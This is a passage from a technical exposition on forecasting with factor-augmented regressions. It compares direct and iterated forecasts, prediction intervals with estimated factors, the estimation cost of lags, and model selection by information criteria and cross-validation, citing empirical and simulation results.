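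y(t+1) = b y(t) + c f(t) + error

f(t+1) = d f(t) + error

The iterated forecast for two months ahead is b²y(t) + c(b+d)f(t). It depends on d, so a poor model of the factor makes the forecast worse even if the equation for the target is right. A direct regression estimates the two combined coefficients, b² and c(b+d), without a model of the factor. The equations for the target and the factor together form a factor-augmented vector autoregression, or FAVAR.

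### Which has forecast better

Marcellino, Stock and Watson compared direct and iterated forecasts of 170 monthly US series from 1959 to 2002, with forecasts starting in 1979 for most series. They used autoregressions without factors, with the number of lags fixed at 4, fixed at 12, or chosen by the AIC or the BIC. Of the eight resulting combinations, an iterated one was the most accurate for 70 percent of the series at 3 months, 75 percent at 6 months, 79 percent at 12 and 81 percent at 24, counting ties. Forecasts from randomly chosen pairs of series gave similar percentages.

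The average differences were smaller than one might expect from these percentages, and they varied by type of series. The table gives the ratio of the direct forecast's mean squared error to that of the iterated forecast with the same lag rule, averaged over the series in each group.

| Series | Lags | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prices, wages and money (35) | 4 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
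| Prices, wages and money (35) | 12 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| All others (135) | 4 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.09 |
| All others (135) | 12 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.11 |

For most series, the direct forecasts were slightly worse than the iterated ones, and more so at long horizons, as one would expect if the main difference were estimation error. The direct method had a clear advantage only for prices, wages and money, and only with 4 lags. The best forecast of these series seems to put slowly declining weights on many past months, which 4 lags cannot capture. A direct regression partly makes up for the missing lags, but adding lags works better. At a 12-month horizon, compared with iterating with 4 lags, iterating with 12 reduced the average squared error for these series by 20 percent, while a direct regression with 4 lags reduced it by only 13 percent.

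Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann repeated the comparison on the same 170 series with factors included. They divided the panel into five groups, such as employment and interest rates, and used the first principal component of each as a factor. The iterated version forecast these five factors from their own past values. Each regression used a rolling window of 120 or 240 months. The table shows average squared errors relative to those of an iterated autoregression with a 120-month window and lags chosen by the AIC.

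| Factor-augmented forecast | Window | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iterated, AIC | 120 | 0.977 | 1.032 | 1.075 | 1.069 |
| Direct, AIC | 120 | 0.985 | 1.045 | 1.129 | 1.252 |
| Direct, modified AIC | 120 | 0.984 | 1.038 | 1.108 | 1.204 |
| Direct, AIC with SURE | 120 | 0.978 | 1.048 | 1.133 | 1.227 |
| Iterated, AIC | 240 | 0.974 | 1.028 | 1.058 | 1.117 |
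| Direct, AIC | 240 | 0.949 | 0.995 | 1.049 | 1.134 |
| Direct, modified AIC | 240 | 0.947 | 0.993 | 1.035 | 1.103 |
| Direct, AIC with SURE | 240 | 0.940 | 0.983 | 1.038 | 1.109 |

With 120 months of data, the iterated forecasts were better on average, and much better at the 24-month horizon. With 240 months, the direct forecasts were better at horizons up to 12 months, and also at 24 months if the model selection allowed for overlap. The modified AIC helped at every horizon with both windows, but never by more than 4 percent. SURE gave mixed results with the short window and better results with the long one. In these results SURE was used only to choose the model, and least squares estimated the final coefficients, so any gain came from choosing better predictors and lags.

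The price, wage and money series have a large effect on these averages. With the 240-month window, the squared bias of the iterated factor forecasts for those series at 24 months was 1.24 times the benchmark's entire mean squared error, compared with 0.25 times for the direct forecasts. For the other 135 series, the iterated forecasts had the smaller squared bias, 0.14 times against 0.22. Iteration therefore looks better when methods are compared by the number of series they forecast best instead of by average error. With the 120-month window, one of the two iterated factor models was the most accurate of the sixteen methods for 36 to 43 percent of the series, depending on the horizon. One of the six direct factor models was the most accurate for 16 to 25 percent.

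Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann also built a simulation to favour direct forecasts. One factor predicted the target, a second predicted the first, and a third predicted the second, so a model chosen for its one-period-ahead forecasts could miss factors that mattered at longer horizons. With highly predictable series and a window of 240 periods, direct forecasts had a squared error 10 percent lower than iterated forecasts at 3 periods ahead, about the same at 6, and 3 percent higher at 12. With a window of 60 periods, the advantage at 3 periods ahead shrank to 1.5 percent and the disadvantage at 12 grew to 15 percent. They conclude that a model has to be quite badly wrong before direct forecasts do better.

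Other evidence is less favourable to iteration. *Forecasting in small open emerging economies Evidence from Thailand* (2025) cites a 2019 study by McCracken and McGillicuddy that found direct forecasts better at long horizons, the opposite of the pattern in the 170 US series. It describes its own results as consistent with that study, but its results for factor models are mixed. The direct factor regression ranked second among the direct methods at 3 and 6 months, and at 12 months it fell behind a dynamic factor model, which forecasts iteratively.

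### Letting the data choose

Since neither method always forecasts better, the forecaster could choose between them separately for each target and horizon. González-Casasús and Schorfheide (2025), in *Misspecification-Robust Shrinkage and Selection for VAR Forecasts and IRFs*, derive a criterion for making this choice in vector autoregressions, in which several series depend on each other's past values.

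If a model is wrong by a fixed amount, the direct method always forecasts better than the iterated method in a long enough sample, because its variance shrinks while the iterated method's bias remains. To keep the choice from becoming trivial, González-Casasús and Schorfheide assume that the model's error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the sample size. Squared bias and variance then stay comparable at every sample size, which better describes the choice a forecaster faces with a few hundred observations.

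Their criterion adds a penalty for estimation error to the in-sample squared error of the h-step forecasts. The forecaster calculates it for direct and iterated versions with different numbers of lags and amounts of shrinkage, and uses the combination with the lowest value. In simulations based on a seven-variable model of the US economy, the criterion selected the direct method in 6 to 32 percent of samples when the model was right. Compared with always iterating, using the criterion increased forecast risk only slightly when the model was right and reduced it substantially when the model was wrong.

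Direct forecasts were not always better when the model was misspecified. Without shrinkage, iterated forecasts were still more accurate in one misspecified design, and direct forecasts were slightly more accurate in another that had stronger omitted effects at lags of four and eight quarters. Shrinkage often narrowed the gap between the two methods. It also reduced the differences between lag lengths, so comparing direct and iterated forecasts using ordinary least squares alone may exaggerate how much the choice of method matters.

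The criterion is right on average but remains noisy however long the sample, because such small model errors cannot be estimated precisely. It also treats every variable as observed, so it does not account for error in estimated factors.

### When estimated factors can pass for data

Noise in a predictor usually biases its coefficient. This bias matters for tests and intervals when it is large relative to the sampling error. When the factors are strong, averaging over N series leaves a bias of order 1/N, while the sampling error is of order 1/√T, so the ratio of the two is √T/N.

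Bai and Ng (2006), in *Confidence Intervals for Diffusion Index Forecasts and Inference for Factor-Augmented Regressions*, prove that the estimated coefficients have the same large-sample distribution as if the factors were observed, provided that √T/N tends to zero as the panel grows, where T is the number of months and N is the number of series. This condition allows the panel to have fewer series than months. With 126 series and 480 months, the ratio is 0.17, but the theorem sets no cutoff for a particular panel.

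The bias is larger when factors are weak. *Bias Correction in Factor-Augmented Regression Models with Weak Factors* (2025) derives the bias for factors that differ in strength and proposes a correction.

### How uncertain the forecast is

Bai and Ng also show how to put an interval around the forecast. The variance of the forecast error has three parts:

σ² + (1/T) z′V₁z + (1/N) α′V₂α

The first part of the forecast error variance, σ², is the variance of future shocks to the target that the factors and lags cannot predict. The second, z′V₁z/T, comes from errors in the estimated coefficients, where z holds the latest values of all the predictors and V₁/T is the covariance matrix of the estimated coefficients. This part grows when the latest values are far from their averages, as in a deep recession. The third, α′V₂α/N, comes from error in estimating the latest month's factors, where α holds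 the factors' coefficients and V₂/N is the covariance matrix of the factor estimates. More months reduce the second part and more series reduce the third, but neither reduces the first.

Suppose the target has a variance of 1 and a single strong factor explains 30 percent of it. The regression has five uncorrelated predictors and 463 rows. The factor is estimated from 126 series with equal loadings, each with as much idiosyncratic variance as common variance. If the errors are independent, future shocks contribute 0.7 to the variance of the forecast error, estimating the coefficients adds about 0.008, and estimating the factor adds about 0.002. A 95 percent interval is the forecast plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of the total, or ±1.65. Ignoring estimation error would give ±1.64.

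Overlapping targets increase the contribution of the coefficients. If all five predictors are as persistent as the one in the earlier example, this contribution rises from 0.008 to about 0.06, and the interval widens to ±1.71. Bai and Ng's variance formula for the coefficients allows the size of the errors to vary but does not account for correlation between errors in different months. At horizons above one month, the forecaster therefore needs a formula that does, such as Newey and West's.

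Bai and Ng tested their intervals on simulated panels of 50 to 200 series and 50 to 400 periods, forecasting four periods ahead. The 95 percent intervals contained the outcome 93 to 96 percent of the time. Intervals for the expected value of the target were less reliable. They leave out future shocks, so errors in the factors matter much more. When the idiosyncratic components were correlated across series and the formula did not account for this, coverage fell as low as 63 percent. A formula that accounted for the correlation raised coverage to between 90 and 94 percent in panels with at least 100 series and 200 periods, but only to 69 percent in the worst case, which had 50 series.

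The interval for the outcome also assumes that future shocks are normally distributed. If this is wrong, more data cannot fix it, because the forecast is for a single outcome, whose shocks do not average out. *Bootstrap prediction intervals for factor models* avoids the assumption by using the bootstrap, which repeatedly re-estimates the model on artificial samples built from the original data. It finds the resulting intervals more accurate than Bai and Ng's when the panel has relatively few series, even if the shocks are normal. For overlapping targets, Djogbenou, Gonçalves and Perron (2015), in *Bootstrap inference in regressions with estimated factors and serial correlation*, adapt the bootstrap to preserve the correlation between neighbouring errors. In their simulations, this improved the coverage of confidence intervals for the coefficients.

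## How lags enter the regression and multiply its coefficients

Lags serve two purposes in a forecasting regression. They allow for delayed effects, such as a rise in interest rates that slows construction several months later. They also smooth out noise. A strike can distort one month's growth in industrial production, so several months together give a better idea of its underlying pace. The forecaster can use lags in four ways:

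| Use of lags | What it adds | Slope coefficients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Own lags | Past values of the target | p |
| Factor lags | Past values of k factors | km |
| Predictor lags | Past values of N individual series | Nq |
| Stacking | Past values of the panel series, before extracting the factors | None directly |

As before, p, m and q include the current month.

Each lag of the target adds only one coefficient. Lags of the factors let economy-wide movements affect the target with a delay, and lags of individual predictors do the same for particular series, such as building permits. A panel has many more series than factors, so predictor lags can add coefficients much faster than factor lags.

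Stacking adds lags to the panel from which the factors are extracted, rather than to the regression. The forecaster treats last month's values as additional series, so a panel of 149 series becomes one of 298, and then extracts principal components as usual. Some methods that build factors for a particular target also scale each lagged series by its predictive power before extracting the components.

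### How factors can already contain lags

Even a regression that uses only the current values of the factors may include lagged effects. Suppose one underlying factor, f, moves the panel, and each series responds to it both immediately and a month later:

xᵢ(t) = λᵢ₀f(t) + λᵢ₁f(t−1) + eᵢ(t)

This is a dynamic factor model, because the series respond to past as well as current values of the factor. Now define F₁(t) = f(t) and F₂(t) = f(t−1). The same equation becomes

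xᵢ(t) = λᵢ₀F₁(t) + λᵢ₁F₂(t) + eᵢ(t)

which is a static model with two factors. Last month's value of f now counts as a second factor for this month. With g dynamic factors and s lags, the same step gives up to g(s+1) static factors, so two dynamic factors with two lags become six static ones. Although the model is called static, the factors themselves can still evolve over time, as *Estimation of Impulse-Response Functions with Dynamic Factor Models* (2022) points out.

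Principal components estimate a rotation of F₁ and F₂. The rotation does not affect a least-squares forecast that uses both components, so a regression on their current values, with m = 1, already makes full use of last month's f.

Setting m to 2 would add F₁(t−1), which is f(t−1), and F₂(t−1), which is f(t−2). Only f(t−2) is new, since f(t−1) was already in the regression, so the forecaster would estimate four coefficients to use three quantities. Least squares would still give an answer because estimation error keeps the two copies of f(t−1) from matching exactly.

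In real panels, some static factors may well be lags of others. *A Distributed Lag Approach to the Generalised Dynamic Factor Model* (2024) cites evidence that static factors usually outnumber the underlying shocks, as this would imply.

The conversion to a static model works only if the lagged effects stop after a fixed number of months, or if the series share a few common patterns of response. Stock and Watson acknowledged that their static model rules out effects with infinitely many lags, and considered how much this matters for forecasts an empirical question. *Long Memory in Intrinsically Dynamic Factor Models* (Wen and Hurvich, 2026) gives a simple case where the conversion fails. If each series' response to a shock fades at its own constant rate, the number of static factors required keeps growing as more series are added to the panel.

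Wen and Hurvich simulated panels with one such factor and very persistent effects. With 100 series and 500 periods, ordinary principal components estimated the common component with a squared error equal to 80 percent of its total squared size. The error was 4 percent for dynamic principal components, which combine past, present and future values of the series. Wen and Hurvich designed these panels to violate the static model, so the gap is probably much larger than in typical data. Dynamic principal components are also harder to use for forecasting because the latest months have no future values. A later method by Mario Forni and co-authors avoids future values but assumes more about the form of the lagged effects. Barigozzi and Hallin (2024), in *The Dynamic, the Static, and the Weak*, review the two approaches and favour the general dynamic model over the more widely used static one.

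Principal components can also miss a lagged effect when only a few series have it. Suppose every series in the panel responds to f(t), but only five also respond to f(t−1). Formally, the panel has two static factors, f(t) and f(t−1), but the second affects too few series for principal components to find it. Gersing, Barigozzi and colleagues (2023), in *The Canonical Decomposition of Factor Models*, estimate that weak factors of this kind explain about 10 percent of the variance of US unemployment and consumer price inflation, and less than 2 percent for industrial production.

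In this example, principal components estimate f(t) well in every month, so setting m to 2 supplies the missing f(t−1) by adding last month's estimate to the regression. Factor lags are therefore more useful when the factors do not already contain them.

Gersing and colleagues also describe an extreme case in which neither factors nor their lags would help. The first series is a sequence of unpredictable shocks, the second repeats the first a month later, the third repeats the second, and so on. No two series are correlated within the same month, so principal components find no common factor. Yet the latest value of the first series perfectly predicts next month's value of the second, so a forecaster of the second series would need the first as a predictor.

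### Counting the coefficients

The regression has one slope coefficient for each monthly value it uses. The target contributes p, each of the k factors contributes m, and each of the N individual predictors contributes q. The total is

K = p + km + Nq

For example, four factors with m = 3 and p = 6 give 6 + 4×3 = 18 coefficients. One more monthly lag adds 4 coefficients with the four factors, compared with 128 if the regression uses 128 individual series. The formula assumes that the target is not one of the N predictors. If it is, the forecaster has to remove the duplicate values.

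### What the coefficients cost

Estimating K coefficients from R rows adds σ²K/(R−K−1) to the expected squared prediction error, a classical result. *Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) gives a short proof. Let Z be the R×K table of predictors and Σ the predictors' covariance matrix.

1. For a given Z, the errors in the coefficients have covariance matrix σ²(Z′Z)⁻¹.
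2. For a new month, these errors add σ² × trace[Σ(Z′Z)⁻¹] to the expected squared forecast error.
3. If the rows are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, (Z′Z)⁻¹ equals Σ⁻¹/(R−K−1) on average.
4. The Σ terms cancel, leaving the trace of a K×K identity matrix, which is K, divided by R−K−1.

The proof also assumes that the model is correct and has no constant to estimate. As a fraction of σ², the cost is K/(R−K−1). The table shows it for 480 rows, or 40 years of monthly data after allowing for the horizon and lags:

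| Predictors | K | Increase in expected squared error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 factors, no lags | 2 | 0.4% |
| 4 factors with m = 3, and p = 6 | 18 | 3.9% |
| 8 factors with m = 12, and p = 12 | 108 | 29% |
| 128 series with q = 1, and p = 6 | 134 | 39% |
| 128 series with q = 3, and p = 6 | 390 | 438% |
| 128 series with q = 6, and p = 6 | 774 | No unique least-squares solution |

The mean squared forecast error added by estimating the coefficients grows faster than the number of coefficients. Using three months of the 128 series instead of one roughly triples K but makes this added error eleven times as large. Because Σ cancels, the added error does not depend on how strongly the predictors are correlated, as long as none is an exact linear combination of the others. A second month of a slow-moving series therefore adds as much error as a completely new series, although it usually adds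 much less information.

An extra predictor has to explain enough of the target to offset the estimation error it adds. With K predictors, the total expected squared error is σ²(R−1)/(R−K−1). Another predictor lowers σ² but raises the ratio that multiplies it, so it reduces the total only if it explains more than 1/(R−K−1) of the variance that the other predictors leave unexplained. With R = 480 rows, this threshold is 0.2 percent for a regression that already has 18 predictors and 1.1 percent for one that has 389.

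These thresholds add up when the forecaster includes lags in blocks. Expanding the 18-coefficient regression in the table to 108 coefficients improves the forecast only if the 90 new terms explain at least 19.5 percent of the remaining variance. Using three months of the 128 series instead of one adds 256 terms, which would have to explain 74 percent of the remaining variance.

A predictor can fail this test even if it affects the target. Hansen (2010), in *Multi-Step Forecast Model Selection*, simulated 50 observations of a series that depends on its own previous value, and looked for the best weighted average of the least-squares forecast and a forecast of zero, the series' true mean. The best weight on the least-squares forecast was close to 1 at one period ahead for every level of persistence he considered, but close to zero at twelve periods ahead for all but the most persistent series.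 If each value is 0.8 times the previous one plus a surprise, the true 12-period coefficient is only 0.07, and estimating it from 50 observations adds more error to the forecast than it removes.

Actual errors are likely to be larger than those in the table. *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares* (2019) shows that, with many predictors, the normal distribution is close to the most favourable case for least squares. In simulations, Sudjianto and Burakov also find that the formula understates the error in small samples when extreme values are common, as they are in macroeconomic data around recessions.

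### Why overlap raises the cost

When targets overlap, Hansen shows, the cost of estimation is approximately σ²B/R, where B takes the place of K. If the predictors are independent of the errors and each has a correlation of ρʲ with its own value j months earlier, then

B = K × [1 + 2 Σⱼ ρʲ(1 − j/h)]

where the sum runs from j = 1 to h−1. The bracket is the cost of each coefficient relative to an ordinary one. At a 12-month horizon, it is the familiar 8.2 for ρ = 0.9, but only 2.7 for ρ = 0.5, and it approaches 12 as ρ approaches 1. With ρ = 0.9, it rises from 2.7 at a 3-month horizon to 12.1 at 24 months.

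This happens only if both the errors and the predictors are persistent. A surprise that affects twelve consecutive targets has little effect on a coefficient if the predictor keeps changing sign over those months, because its contributions largely cancel, but they accumulate if the predictor stays high. *Prediction Risk and Estimation Risk of the Ridgeless Least Squares Estimator* (2023) similarly finds that correlation between the errors does not affect prediction risk when the rows of predictors are independent.

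For the regression with 18 coefficients and 480 rows, ρ = 0.9 raises the amount that estimation error adds to the mean squared forecast error at a 12-month horizon from about 4 percent of σ² to about 31 percent. The second figure is rough because the formula is for large samples and own lags are not independent of the errors. But it suggests that estimation error can be large even in a modest factor regression if the predictors move slowly. Interest-rate spreads and the logarithm of housing starts move slowly, whereas monthly changes in inflation tend to reverse quickly.

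Forecasters who want lags of every series need an alternative to ordinary least squares. In *Who Saw It Coming?*, Stevanović (2026) forecasts inflation using four lags each of about 128 series, eight principal components and the target. That makes roughly 550 predictors for about 730 months of data. Even under ideal conditions, least squares would more than quadruple the expected squared error, so he uses methods such as the lasso, which penalises large coefficients.

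Another option is to compress the lags. Goulet Coulombe, Leroux and colleagues (2020), in *Macroeconomic Data Transformations Matter*, extract a few principal components from the recent values of a single series. These components are weighted moving averages of the series. With two components per series, 12 months of 128 series would need 256 coefficients instead of 1,536. That is still a lot, so they also use methods that shrink coefficients or select predictors. They find that the best predictor set for each target nearly always includes ordinary factors from the whole panel as well. Other methods restrict the coefficients on successive lags to follow a smooth curve.

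### Forecasting with and without lags

Stock and Watson's test on 215 US series from 1970 to 1998 compared several of these uses of lags, at horizons of 6, 12 and 24 months. The targets were four measures of real activity and four price indexes. They compared three versions of the regression, using the BIC to choose the number of factors and lags afresh each month:

| Version | Factors (k) | Monthly values of each factor (m) | Monthly values of the target (p) | Largest possible K |
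| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Factor lags and own lags | 1 to 4 | 1 to 3 | 0 to 6 | 18 |
| Own lags only | 1 to 12 | 1 | 0 to 6 | 18 |
| No lags | 1 to 12 | 1 | 0 | 12 |

The version with no lags also leaves out the target's current value. The limits on K matter most early in the test. Under the ideal conditions, 18 coefficients would add 20 percent to the expected squared error of the first 12-month forecast, which has 109 rows available, but 4 percent to that of the last, which has 444.

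The next table gives the mean squared errors at the 12-month horizon relative to those of an autoregression.

| Target | Factor lags and own lags | Own lags only | No lags |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Industrial production | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Personal income | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Manufacturing and trade sales | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Employment | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Consumer prices | 0.72 | 0.71 | 1.30 |
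| Consumption deflator | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.40 |
| Consumer prices excluding food and energy | 0.84 | 0.85 | 1.55 |
| Producer prices | 0.83 | 0.82 | 2.40 |

For real activity, the regression with no lags did at least as well as the one with own lags. Stock and Watson found this surprising because it implies that the current factors account for essentially all the predictable movement in these series. It is less surprising if the factors already contain lags. The differences between versions are also small relative to the uncertainty. Each of the three ratios for industrial production has a standard error of about 0.26, but this is for the comparison with the autoregression. Comparisons between the versions may be more precise because their forecast errors are probably similar.

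Price forecasts, by contrast, became much worse without the target's own values. The relative error for consumer prices rose from 0.71 to 1.30, and all four price forecasts became less accurate than the autoregression's. The same happened at 6 and 24 months.

Much of this probably comes from the price targets, which are average future inflation minus the latest month's inflation. Suppose inflation is 3 percent, jumps to 6 percent for one month because of a temporary rise in petrol prices, then averages 3 percent over the following year. The target is 3 minus 6, or −3. The latest change in inflation, +3, strongly suggests that the target will be negative. Factors average over many series, so they mostly miss a jump that is specific to one price index. The real-activity targets do not subtract the latest month's growth, so they avoid this problem.

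To test stacking, Stock and Watson used the 149 series with complete records and added one lag of each. With own lags in the regression, stacking raised the average 12-month relative error for real activity from 0.77 to 0.80 and left the average for prices unchanged. It slightly lowered the error for industrial production (from 0.67 to 0.65) and producer prices (from 0.85 to 0.81), but raised it for employment from 0.88 to 1.02. Without own lags, stacking raised the average error for both groups. One possible reason is that a series' idiosyncratic noise often persists from one month to the next, so its lag repeats some of the same noise, much like the closely related series that made the factors worse in Boivin and Ng's simulations.

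Regressions with factor lags may forecast real activity better because they use fewer factors, rather than because of the lags. Adding factor lags to own lags reduced the average error for real activity from 0.76 to 0.68, but the version with factor lags could use at most four factors, while the version with own lags only could use up to twelve. Stock and Watson also ran regressions with own lags, no factor lags and a fixed number of factors. With two, three or four factors, the average error was between 0.66 and 0.68.

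The number of factors mattered more than their lags. Forecasts of real activity that used own lags and a single factor were slightly worse than the autoregression's, with an average relative error of 1.02. The first factor mainly reflects output and employment, so the target's own past probably contains much of the same information. Adding the second factor, which mainly reflects interest-rate spreads, unemployment and capacity utilisation, reduced the error to 0.68. For prices, own lags and a single factor gave the best forecasts, with an average relative error of 0.72, compared with 0.82 when the BIC chose the number of factors. A forecaster in 1970 could not have known to use one factor for prices and at least two for real activity.

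## Choosing factors and lag lengths

Principal components analysis ranks factors by how much of the panel's variance they explain, without using the target, so the leading factors need not be the best predictors of the target. In the earlier three-series example, the component that contrasted housing with output and employment explained less than half as much variance as the first, but it might well predict a target such as construction jobs better.

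In *Model Selection in Factor-Augmented Regressions with Estimated Factors*, Djogbenou (2017) extracted six factors from 130 US macroeconomic series and six from 147 financial series, then looked for those that predicted the next quarter's return on US shares in excess of the Treasury bill rate. The paper's proposed cross-validation method chose only the third macroeconomic factor, which mainly reflects interest-rate spreads, and the third financial factor, which reflects market risk. It left out the first macroeconomic factor, which reflects production and employment. This evidence concerns fit within the sample rather than forecasts.

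Groen and Kapetanios (2009), in *Model Selection Criteria for Factor-Augmented Regressions*, treat the number of factors in the panel as an upper limit. The forecaster still has to decide which factors to include in the regression and how many lags to use.

### Information criteria and the size of the search

The usual tools are the AIC and the BIC. For a regression with K slope coefficients and R rows, they are

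AIC = ln(σ̂²) + 2K/R

BIC = ln(σ̂²) + K ln(R)/R

where σ̂² is the average squared residual. The model with the lowest value wins. With 463 rows, another coefficient has to reduce the average squared residual by at least 0.4 percent to satisfy the AIC and by 1.3 percent to satisfy the BIC.

If the errors are independent, the AIC selects a useless predictor about 16 percent of the time, however long the sample. The BIC does so 1.3 percent of the time with 463 rows, and less often as the sample grows, but it also rejects more predictors that would help. A predictor improves the forecast if it explains more than about 1/R of the remaining variance. Fitting its coefficient reduces the in-sample error by roughly another 1/R by chance, so the break-even in-sample improvement is about 2/R, which is the AIC's penalty. With 463 rows, the BIC's penalty is three times as large. At longer horizons, overlapping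 targets make both penalties too small, which is why Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann modified the AIC.

In their version with factor lags and own lags, Stock and Watson let the BIC choose among four values of k, three of m and seven of p, for a total of 84 models. The search is this small because factors and lags enter in a fixed order. A model with the second factor must also include the first, and a model with a factor's value from two months ago must also include its two more recent values.

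Dropping these restrictions makes the search much larger. The biggest of the 84 models has 18 terms, and including or excluding each one separately gives 2¹⁸, or 262,144, possible models. Repeating that search for 336 simulated forecasts would take 88 million regressions. With six monthly values of 128 series and of the target, there are 774 candidate terms, and the number of possible models has 233 digits. Pesaran and colleagues note that evaluating every model is infeasible when there are hundreds of candidates.

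A larger search is also more likely to select useless predictors by chance. Among 18 useless and uncorrelated candidates, the AIC would keep about three on average, and the BIC would keep at least one about 21 percent of the time.

Groen and Kapetanios compromise by adding lags of the target variable in order, from 0 to 12 lags, but allowing any subset of eight factors, which gives 13 × 2⁸ = 3,328 models.

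### Allowing for error in the factors

Estimated factors create a further problem for the BIC. Suppose the target depends only on the first factor. Its estimate contains noise, so the regression misses part of its effect. If another estimated factor is correlated with that noise, adding it improves the fit even though the true factor behind it is irrelevant.

The spurious improvement in fit can be of order 1/min(N, T), as it can when counting the factors in the panel, so the BIC's penalty of ln(T)/T is too small if the panel has many more months than series. With 126 series and 800 months, the improvement and the penalty are about equal (1/N is 0.0079 and ln(T)/T is 0.0084), ignoring constants that depend on the data.

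Groen and Kapetanios multiply the penalty on each factor by 1 + T/N and leave the penalty on own lags unchanged. With p own values and the current values of k factors, the modified BIC is

ln(σ̂²) + (ln(T)/T) × [p + k(1 + T/N)]

(The formulas Groen and Kapetanios print make every penalty twice as large, for own lags as well as factors.) They modify the Hannan–Quinn criterion in the same way. This criterion replaces the BIC's ln(T) with 2 ln(ln(T)), which puts its penalty between those of the AIC and the BIC. Groen and Kapetanios prove that the modified criteria are consistent, meaning that as N and T grow, they almost always select the smallest set of estimated factors that contains all the relevant information.

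Consistent selection can conflict with accurate forecasting. With 126 series and 800 months, the modified BIC selects a factor only if it reduces the residual variance by at least 6 percent, compared with 0.8 percent for the ordinary BIC. With 120 months, the modified threshold is 7.5 percent, so a much longer sample barely lowers it. A factor that explained 3 percent of the remaining variance would clearly improve the forecasts, but the modified BIC would usually leave it out.

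*Boosting diffusion indices* (Bai and Ng, 2009) had proposed a different correction, which adds (β̂′Σβ̂/σ̂²) × ln(N)/N to the BIC, where β̂ holds the factors' coefficients and Σ measures the error in the estimated factors. Groen and Kapetanios compared the criteria on simulated panels, with a maximum of eight factors. The table shows the average number of factors selected in 1,000 samples of 100 series and 400 periods, where the factors explained about two-thirds of the target's variance.

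| True number | BIC | Modified BIC | Modified Hannan–Quinn | Bai and Ng's criterion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.90 | 1.03 | 1.25 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 4.20 | 1.62 | 1.89 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 5.25 | 2.77 | 3.26 | 0.26 |
| 6 | 6.25 | 3.48 | 4.56 | 0.24 |

The BIC chose too many factors, and the modified criteria chose too few when there were several. Bai and Ng's criterion usually chose none. Its result depends on the estimate of Σ, and Groen and Kapetanios used the covariance of the factors as a proxy, which may have made the penalty too large.

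A forecaster might want to keep the extra factors that the BIC selected. In this simulation the target depended on the individual series, including their idiosyncratic components, so principal components beyond the true number of factors could carry some information about the target.

Another simulation by Groen and Kapetanios avoids this complication. The panel had four factors, and the target depended only on the first. They measured how far each criterion's selection was from the correct one. The modified BIC did better than the BIC in 18 of 25 combinations of N and T. But it did worse in panels with many more periods than series, the case the correction is meant for. With 30 series and 400 periods, its error score was 2.9 times the BIC's, probably because its penalty was so large that it often excluded the relevant factor. The modified Hannan–Quinn criterion, which has a smaller penalty,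 did better than the ordinary version in 24 of the 25 combinations.

They also forecast US consumer price inflation (measured by the personal consumption deflator) and the federal funds rate from 1973 to 2008, using 106 predictors and a rolling window of 156 months. The table shows their results as mean squared errors relative to an autoregression.

| Target and horizon | BIC | Modified BIC | Modified Hannan–Quinn | Bai and Ng's criterion |
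| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inflation, 1 month | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| Inflation, 12 months | 1.11 | 0.98 | 1.37 | 1.05 |
| Funds rate, 1 month | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Funds rate, 12 months | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

The modified BIC gave the best forecasts in all four cases, but only its 3 percent improvement for one-month inflation was statistically significant, at the 10 percent level. Its gains for the funds rate came mostly from before 1985. From 1985 onward, the mean squared error of one-month funds rate forecasts was 42 percent higher than the autoregression's with the modified BIC and 86 percent higher with the ordinary BIC.

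### Cross-validation

The forecaster can test each model on data left out of the estimation instead of calculating a penalty. In leave-one-out cross-validation, the forecaster omits one month, estimates each model on the other months and predicts the omitted one. After repeating this for every month, the forecaster picks the model with the lowest average squared error.

Djogbenou shows that this method is inconsistent for factor regressions. In a large sample it will reject any model that lacks a relevant factor, but it will keep choosing models with unnecessary ones. Suppose a model already has all the relevant factors, and the forecaster adds a useless predictor. If the predictors are observed, the average squared error changes by approximately

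(σ²/T) × (2 − X)

where X is the square of a standard normal draw. The 2 is a penalty for the extra coefficient, and X is the luck of the sample. Both terms shrink at the same rate, so more data never separates them. Leave-one-out cross-validation keeps the useless predictor whenever X exceeds 2, which happens 16 percent of the time, as with the AIC.

Estimating the factors adds another error, of order 1/min(N, T). If the panel has far fewer series than months, this error is larger than the penalty, and the choice between two adequate models depends mainly on noise in the factors.

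Leave-d-out cross-validation fixes this by estimating on much less data. The forecaster randomly draws κ months, estimates the regression on them and predicts the other d = T − κ months, then repeats this many times and averages the squared errors. Each coefficient now adds about σ²/κ to the expected squared error, instead of σ²/T. If κ grows, but more slowly than both N and T, this addition eventually outweighs chance variation in the sample and the error in the estimated factors. Djogbenou suggests setting κ to min(N, T) raised to the power ¾. With 100 series and 200 months, each regression then uses 32 months and predicts the other 168.

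Djogbenou also proposes a bootstrap version, which increases the penalty on each coefficient by inflating the residuals in the artificial samples. In simulations with 100 series and 200 periods, the panel had four factors, two of which affected the target. The table shows how often each method selected exactly those two.

| Method | Correct selections |
| --- | --- |
| Leave-one-out cross-validation | 63.8% |
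| Modified BIC | 68.7% |
| Bootstrap | 87.0% |
| Leave-d-out cross-validation | 88.4% |

When leave-one-out cross-validation chose the wrong number of factors, it usually chose too many, while the modified BIC usually chose too few. Leave-one-out cross-validation did well when the target depended on all four factors, because there were no unnecessary factors to choose.

Like the modified BIC, leave-d-out cross-validation can omit factors that would slightly improve the forecasts. With 126 series and 800 months, κ is about 38, so each coefficient adds 2.6 percent of σ² to the method's estimate of mean squared forecast error, compared with about 0.1 percent in a regression on all 800 months. Djogbenou's proof assumes independent errors with constant variance, so it does not cover overlapping targets, where a randomly drawn estimation month may share most of its target with a month in the test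 set.

### Boosting

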